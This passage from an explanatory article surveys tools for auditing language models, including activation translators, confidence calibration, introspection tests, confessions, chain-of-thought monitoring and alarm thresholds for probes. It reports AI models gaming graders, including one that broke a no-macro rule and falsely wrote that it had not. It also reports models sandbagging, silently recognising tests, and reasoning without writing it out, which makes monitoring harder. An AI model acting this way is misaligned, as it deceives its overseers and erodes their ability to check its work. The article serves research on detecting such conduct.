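The two reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Zhang and Turner suggest that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of the description. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word still reached 0.67. The false claims may also follow the theme of the text closely enough for the reconstructor to learn the pattern.

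Training removes material that carries no information. When every warm-start description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence was gone from the output 12% of the way through the reinforcement stage. An operator can therefore expect training to remove a fixed irrelevant phrase, but not a false detail that varies with the text.

### Tests with known answers

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses the open model Qwen3-8B in tests built around three things an operator might want to find out.

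In one test, the researchers looked for knowledge that the model has but cannot report. They gave it blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations must have held information that the model failed to use when asked directly. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

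In another test, a judge had to work out from a description of one activation whether a hint had misled the model. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered that question wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again, to learn whether it had caused the mistake. The judge then read a description of the activation at the last square and had to identify the cause. Scores rose early in training and then stayed flat, whatever the researchers changed.

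Denamganaï ran a harder version on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with worse results. In some conversations a hint, such as a professor's opinion, changed the model's answer to D, while in others the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, but a probe on the activation just before the answer could partly separate them, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on two sets of questions and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint; they described the question and its topic. The descriptions covered only that position, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint, but an operator relying on these would have missed something that a simple probe could detect.

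Bazzani and Mossing also tested for silent fabrication. They gave Qwen 62 office tasks, such as looking up a citation or checking a status, that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which it reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. Descriptions of the activations at the invented value sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model's internal state marked the value as made up. The false-alarm rate on honest records was about 1%. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the tool. Two autoencoders built the same way may differ greatly in how many fabrications they reveal, so an operator would have to test the one in use.

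### Use in audits of Claude models

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude models before release. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate trace of the model's internal steps supported the interpretation that it had calculated the answer early.

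In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they described the added line as a way to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar unspoken reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

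Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They used the tool to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged on all eleven sets the researchers tried.

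These percentages are useful for comparing sets of prompts, but they don't show how often the model believed it was in a test. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed test awareness less often than the model's own text did, because they covered only 50 of several thousand tokens and usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested.

The tool has also helped AI agents that audit other models. According to Noqta (2026), a technology website, agents using it found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it.

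### False claims about the input

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the operator can compare them with the text. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Such errors are common. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named things and 24% of its claims about details.

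Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because they found that true claims recur more often than false ones. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

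Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts as directly. A description that misnames a chronicle may still be right that the model suspects it is being tested, but visible errors give operators reason to doubt the claims they cannot verify.

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of what had been said, then changed one or two claims in each to make up to eight false versions, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model read only the description of one activation and picked the account that matched it. Because the false accounts could sometimes be identified without a relevant description, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from unrelated conversations and counted only the improvement over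 that baseline.

The reader ranked the true account above a false one 61.5% of the time with the right descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 56.3% of the time with unrelated ones. The improvement was 5.2 points out of a possible 43.7, or 12%, compared with about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. A reader with the conversation itself achieved 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better for recognising which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed the general subject but lost most of the details. An activation oracle did no better, with 19% on Gemma, although Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text.", which is not how its developers use it.

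An operator who can read the conversation doesn't need a translator for facts of this kind. The result still matters because these are the easy cases, and a readout that doesn't distinguish trademark from copyright may also fail to distinguish a model's guesses from facts it recalls.

Denamganaï cites research by Li and colleagues showing that translators often report information they have stored themselves rather than information stored in the model they are describing. If a model produced "Sweden" only because Lindgren's name sounds Swedish, a translator that has stored the fact that she was Swedish might describe that fact as if the original model had stored it too.

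### Blind spots and overlong training

It seems sensible to train an oracle on activations from the very model it will examine. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found in July 2026 that this can backfire. They made versions of Qwen3-8B that each kept one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different versions. The results are for models that gave hints about their word:

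| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was particularly bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a model that kept both words secret. A probe applied to the oracle's own activations could still identify the missing word, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. Undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's middle layers partly restored the word to its answers. The word had been present throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle had probably learned to ignore it.

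The experiment covers one small model and five words, but it gives operators a reason to be careful when a model is updated. If the new version has acquired a constant bad habit, an oracle retrained on its activations may learn to ignore that habit. Operators could guard against this with little effort by keeping an older oracle and comparing its answers with the new one's.

Natural language autoencoders can also get worse with more training. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 iterations each. In the first 100 iterations, scores rose on every test they tracked. After that, the tool kept getting better at finding secret words but got worse at identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Reconstruction improved throughout. The researchers suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation gradually displace information useful to an auditor.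 The fall in plausible claims from 21% to 7.6% in Zhang and Turner's experiment fits this explanation, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the larger Claude models. Choosing the version with the best reconstruction score could easily produce a less informative tool.

### Attempted remedies

The standard verbaliser receives the activation from a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing gave theirs activations from 28 layers, which helped it find secret words that were easier to read in early layers. Adding a summary of the activations at earlier tokens made it better at identifying the period of a book but had little effect on the other tests.

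To reduce false claims, the researchers continued training for 50 iterations with an added reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate and most other results held up, but the tool became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

Applying the truthfulness reward throughout training made the verbaliser vague. Given a notice about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the standard version wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The version trained with the reward from the start produced "likely university setting", which is safe but tells an operator very little. The reward also does not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge cannot check them, so it may make the descriptions better summaries of the text without making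 them more reliable about the model.

None of these changes improved results on the test about misleading hints. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï used probes and found some of this information in other models, which suggests that at least part of the problem lies in the translation.

The compute required limits how an operator can use these tools. An autoencoder for a Claude model generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of the activations over a stretch of text. Longer stretches made fabrications easier to detect, until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage, but they made secret words harder to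 find, because those showed up mainly at a single token. For a service with many users, it would make more sense to run a lightweight probe on everything and translate only the activations around an alarm.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a readout with less room for invention. Their Concept Lens has the model suggest short phrases that might fit an activation, then scores each phrase by how closely the activations it produces in the same model match the original. Sounding likely does not raise a phrase's score. The researchers tested the method on prompts that required an unstated intermediate idea, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". The right phrase ranked in the top ten in 37% or 55% of cases, depending on how the method read the activations, compared with 22% for an earlier method that uses a fixed list of phrases. Most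 failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases.

In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, one consistent and one self-contradictory. Its activations matched the phrase "youngest person" on the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" on the other. The model had apparently detected the contradiction but did not mention it in its answer.

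## Asking the model about its own state

Unlike translating activations, asking the model a question doesn't require access to its internals or a lot of computing. The bank's reviewer can type "How sure are you about this interest rate?" into any chatbot, including one whose developer keeps its activations private, and can ask about anything that seems doubtful at the time. But the network that produced the doubtful answer also produces the reply, so a fault that affected the answer may well affect the reply too.

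### Stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level.

A calibrated model can still be useless for finding mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of every 100 questions right and attaches "80%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. Another chatbot might state 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It is far too confident in its wrong answers, but an alarm that flags anything below 97% would catch them all. An alarm works if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, but someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer needs the number itself to be accurate.

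The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer stated at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, a wrong answer at 50% adds 0.25, and a right answer at 90% adds 0.01.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 0.117 at its standard setting. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would score by guessing among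 the four options and stating 25% every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of the newest.

Newer models can still be overconfident on harder work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit of models that answer questions by using tools, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. A user who took the 98% literally would expect about 2 mistakes in 100 answers and get about 18. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

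The gap was far larger in research mathematics. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

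The model's estimates still had some value for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use the estimates to choose where to start, but not to judge the odds of success. Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, since a list of the problems with the highest estimates tends to include overestimates. The AUROC is also rough, because there were only nine successes.

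A model's stated confidence can be wrong even when its activations contain a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one direction in the activations that gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right, and another that governs the confidence the model states. The cosine similarity between them was below 0.04, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are identical, so the two readings can vary almost independently. A system that read the internal estimate and adjusted the stated confidence to match improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the activations, and an operator with that access could simply display the internal estimate.

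### Testing introspection by injection

Answers about a model's internal state are harder to check than answers about loan terms, because usually nobody knows what the right answer is. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of using a calculator was suspect only because it had no calculator. Researchers get round this by putting something known into the activations and then asking about it. A typical injection test has three steps:

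1. Record the model's activations for a word such as "volcanoes" and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that stands for the concept.
2. Add that direction to the activations while the model processes an unrelated text. The text itself stays the same.
3. Ask the model whether anything was altered, what was inserted, or where.

Asking a model only whether anything changed is a poor test. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hahami and colleagues in which the injection itself made models more likely to answer yes. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

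Rubin and colleagues therefore asked about location. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", altered the activations at one of them and asked which it was. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The model did not have to name what they had inserted, which was a concept in half of the trials and a random direction in the other half. If h is the activation at one token, v the inserted direction with length 1, r the length of a typical activation and α the strength, the altered activation is

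h + α × r × v

The researchers also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the position where the model was about to answer. OLMo's developers have published its weights from many stages of training, so the comparison could cover early versions too. These are the results at strength 4:

| Version of the model and place of the injection | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
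| Early in training, after the first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, after the first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, after the seventh layer | 83.1% | 37.7% |

In the first row, the location of the injection could be read almost perfectly from the activations at the point where the model answered, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. An operator who asks a model whether anything is wrong and gets a "no" therefore learns little, because the information may be in the activations without affecting the reply.

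Moving the injection from the seventh layer to the first raised the same model's accuracy from 38% to 90%, so the gap is not a fixed limit on what the model can report. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 288 labelled trials and the model had no examples.

I would expect many readers to find the 90% impressive, but the next result makes it less so.

A probe could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random. In other untrained networks, with a stronger injection and no question in the prompt, a trace was still detectable 256 tokens after the last sentence. Attention carries the disturbance forward even without training. A model can learn to report such a trace without having any wider ability to inspect its own processing.

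The injected direction was also four times as long as a typical activation. A model invents a loan term through its ordinary processing, and this experiment doesn't show whether that would produce an internal signal the model could report.

### Training models to admit misbehaviour

Developers can also train a model to give better reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can follow an answer with a second output, called a confession, if the operator requests one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer.

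In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even though the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model listed the word counts as an instruction it had not met.

OpenAI then deliberately used a weak grader to train a model on both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a programming task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, denying the cheat might also succeed half the time, but showing exactly how it worked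 is easy to do and to verify. Admitting the cheat earns more reward than denying it if the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

The argument is weaker for a confession that reports no problems. To verify it, the grader has to check the whole answer, which is as hard as it would be without the confession. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that nearly all the missed failures were cases of confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. For example, a chatbot that learned a false interest rate in training would state that rate and report no problem.

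Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The detection rate also depends on how often the model misbehaved. It left about 9% of its violations unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to admit a specific failure. The untrained model had often said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, where the model had a reason to score badly on purpose because a high score would stop its release. Most of the misses on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

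Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions, which have a fixed structure, may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning the model had written beforehand.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be more than a commentary. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row for each token. A longer calculation has to pass intermediate results through the text, where an operator can read them. In practice the operator often has another model read them, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

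*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring models' reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. It could be lost if models no longer need to write as much or gain more control over what they write.

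AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The same group had earlier forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

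The evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on problems with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. Compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. In AISI's December results, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

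*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than expected. The technology news site The Stack reported in September that OpenAI's documentation for Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both the 2025 paper and the March tests, said that OpenAI's safety strategy had no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

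In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes. Models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their initial training gives them a lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. (A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.) Some changes to the network's design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In the March study, however, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one small model's control more than tenfold, so the effect seems to depend on the training. Lower perplexity is a basic aim of model development, and Wang and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as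 models improve.

Taylor, giving a personal view in 2026, wrote that models that deliberately do bad things can usually still be caught through their written reasoning or their admissions. These are less useful to an operator looking for honest mistakes, because a model that hasn't detected a mistake is unlikely to mention it in either place.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning according to how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's output. The reward requires neither labels nor a monitor. After other training had degraded three models' reasoning, the extra stage made it easier to monitor. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

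Reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it, though. If the bank's chatbot writes "The rate is 4.9%, so I will give 4.9%", the reviewer knows what the answer will be but can't tell whether the model recalled the rate or made it up.

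## Turning a score into an alarm

The bank's reviewer can't read a score for every conversation, so an engineer sets a threshold and the system raises an alarm only when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more invented loan terms but also causes more false alarms.

### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations and invents a loan term in 100 of them. A readout with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999. The reviewer receives 10,094 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 are real. If the chatbot failed in one conversation out of ten, 91% of the same readout's alarms would be real.

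Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour from a partial record, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. At the paper's assumed base rate of 8%, a monitor that catches 75% of cases can meet this standard with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. At the bank's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%, or one false alarm in 31,000 healthy conversations.

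Precision also depends on how closely the healthy cases resemble the unhealthy ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for AI agents that have started to follow an attacker's instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. Its precision was 12% when all the healthy runs were ordinary and 4% when all of them resembled attacks.

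Engineers rarely know the true base rate, so they can't easily choose a threshold by its precision. They do know how many alarms their reviewers can handle, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes using that capacity to set the false-alarm rate. If the bank's reviewer has time for 200 false alarms per million conversations, the threshold is the score that only 0.02% of healthy conversations exceed. A coarse score may have no such threshold. If a readout gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and 1% of healthy conversations score 10, even a threshold that flags only 10s will flag 1% of healthy conversations.

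### Setting the threshold

As the *AgentDecept* probe for falsification showed, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a readout will work within a limit on false alarms. If every failure scores above 92 of 100 healthy conversations and below the other eight, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold low enough to catch any failure also flags those eight healthy conversations, so the readout can't catch any failures when false alarms are limited to 5% of healthy conversations.

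*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real case much like this. An AI agent read tool results in which an attacker had planted instructions, and a probe estimated whether the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUROC on single attempts was 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten and set the threshold so that at most 5% of cases would have a false alarm on one or more attempts. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

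Repeated checks make the limit harder to meet. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% in ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 64% in twenty. An engineer should therefore count false alarms per conversation or task, since that is the rate the reviewer has to deal with.

The engineer also needs enough healthy cases. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m healthy conversations. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance that none of the m conversations exceeded it would be 0.95ᵐ. This drops below 5% when m reaches 59, so the engineer needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

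This guarantee holds only if the service's traffic resembles those cases. In Gao's experiment with the agent, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test cases. For the probe at 18.7%, Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets of cases probably differed.

### Adding a second check

The bank can reduce its 9,999 false alarms by sending every flagged conversation to a second, more careful check. Suppose that check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones:

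| | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The reviewer now has fewer than 200 alarms to read, but the combined checks miss nine more failures. The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so a healthy conversation wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other healthy conversation to be flagged by the second. If both checks flag the bank's unusual but genuine product names as invented, the second might keep half of the false alarms, leaving the reviewer with about 5,000 of them and a precision below 2%.

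Checks that use different evidence are less likely to share mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. A probe scores every exchange, and a separate language model reads the text of those the probe flags. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with that model's scores than the scores of two text-reading models did with each other.

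In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe's threshold can be this low because users don't notice when an exchange is escalated, whereas a wrong refusal would affect them directly. The 0.05% includes real attacks as well as false alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about where probes are useful. Its best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, too few for the probe to be the only alarm. It detected far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable for a first filter if it is practical to run a second check on every conversation the probe flags.

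### From token scores to a conversation score

An alarm needs one score for the whole conversation, and the mean, the maximum and the last token's score are not the only options. A moving average smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, and the system keeps its highest value. One version averages a fixed window, such as ten tokens. Another, the exponential moving average, updates a single stored number:

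new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × old average

A probe can also learn during training which tokens matter, and then score the conversation as a weighted average of its token scores. An attention probe calculates a relevance r for each token and gives that token the weight eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all tokens.

The table compares these methods on invented scores. The fault is ten consecutive tokens that each score 5. The stray token is a single token in a healthy text that wrongly scores 8. All other tokens score 0. The weighted average uses each token's score as its relevance.

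| Method | Fault in 1,000 tokens | Fault in 100,000 tokens | Stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Highest exponential average (α = 0.5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.0 | 0.07 | 6.0 |

The maximum preserves the brief fault that the mean nearly erases, but it responds even more strongly to a single stray token, and long texts contain more of those. If one healthy token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, the maximum raises a false alarm in about 1% of 1,000-token texts and 63% of 100,000-token texts. The weighted average works in the shorter text, but in the longer one the small weights of 99,990 irrelevant tokens together outweigh the fault. Only the ten-token average clearly separates the fault from the stray token at both lengths, although it would weaken the signal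 from a fault of one or two tokens.

A fault can also last longer. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, and McKenzie and colleagues detected this best by taking the mean of the token scores or one of two kinds of weighted average. Using only the last token's score consistently worked badly.

Training has to suit the method too. Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on an opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share. They therefore averaged the scores over a 16-token window and gave the most weight to errors at the positions with the highest scores, so the probe could score a harmless opening low without penalty. When using the probe, they replaced the window with an exponential average, which requires storing only one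 number.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that some attention probes can also run during generation with little compute, by updating two running sums with each new token.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues had to solve these problems for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a widely used product. Their probes check prompts for cyberattack requests. The training set had only 3,175 examples, including 41 multi-turn conversations, and nearly all the examples were short, whereas a prompt in actual use can contain a million tokens. The team tested long prompts by placing attack requests before, after or within large amounts of copied code. They also tested conversations that gradually turned malicious, known tricks for getting around safeguards, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

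| Method | Healthy short prompts flagged | Healthy long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Highest exponential average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
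| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Irrelevant code diluted the signal in the first two designs. Keeping the highest scores prevented this but flagged many harmless long prompts. The researchers chose the design that applies attention within ten-token windows and keeps the highest-scoring window. The weight on each token then depends only on the tokens in its window, however long the prompt is.

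Training on long prompts also helped. An ordinary attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of long attacks, but the training took 22 times as much compute. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found another probe that did about as well overall as the selected one, and neither was trained on long examples.

No design handled every case. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The team reports that its techniques don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

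To choose thresholds, the researchers combined the errors into one number, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They had earlier counted it fifty times as much. With that earlier weighting, the selected design flagged only 0.2% of healthy short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, and 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%. The weighting also affected which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A probe can also have a low combined error despite a serious weakness. The probe that took the mean had a combined error of only 6.2% but missed nearly every long attack.

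The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Flash read fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for all of them. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

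### Stopping the model or only watching it

An alarm can detect a failure too late to prevent it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) includes, for comparison, a rule that can detect a runaway response but raises an alarm only on the last token, when the response has reached its length limit. To stop the bank's chatbot before a customer reads a false interest rate, the probe has to run while the model is writing.

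*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software for this purpose. The engineer writes a short file that specifies which layer and tokens to read, which probe receives the activations and whether the probe may interrupt the response. An inline probe runs between tokens and can stop the response, so the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and only records its results while the model keeps generating.

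The engineer can set a time limit for an inline probe, such as 250 milliseconds, and has to decide what happens if the probe exceeds it or crashes. The system can either fail open, which lets the response continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for monitoring quality and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a response cut short. The bank's system might fail closed when the chatbot quotes a rate and fail open when it gives branch opening hours.

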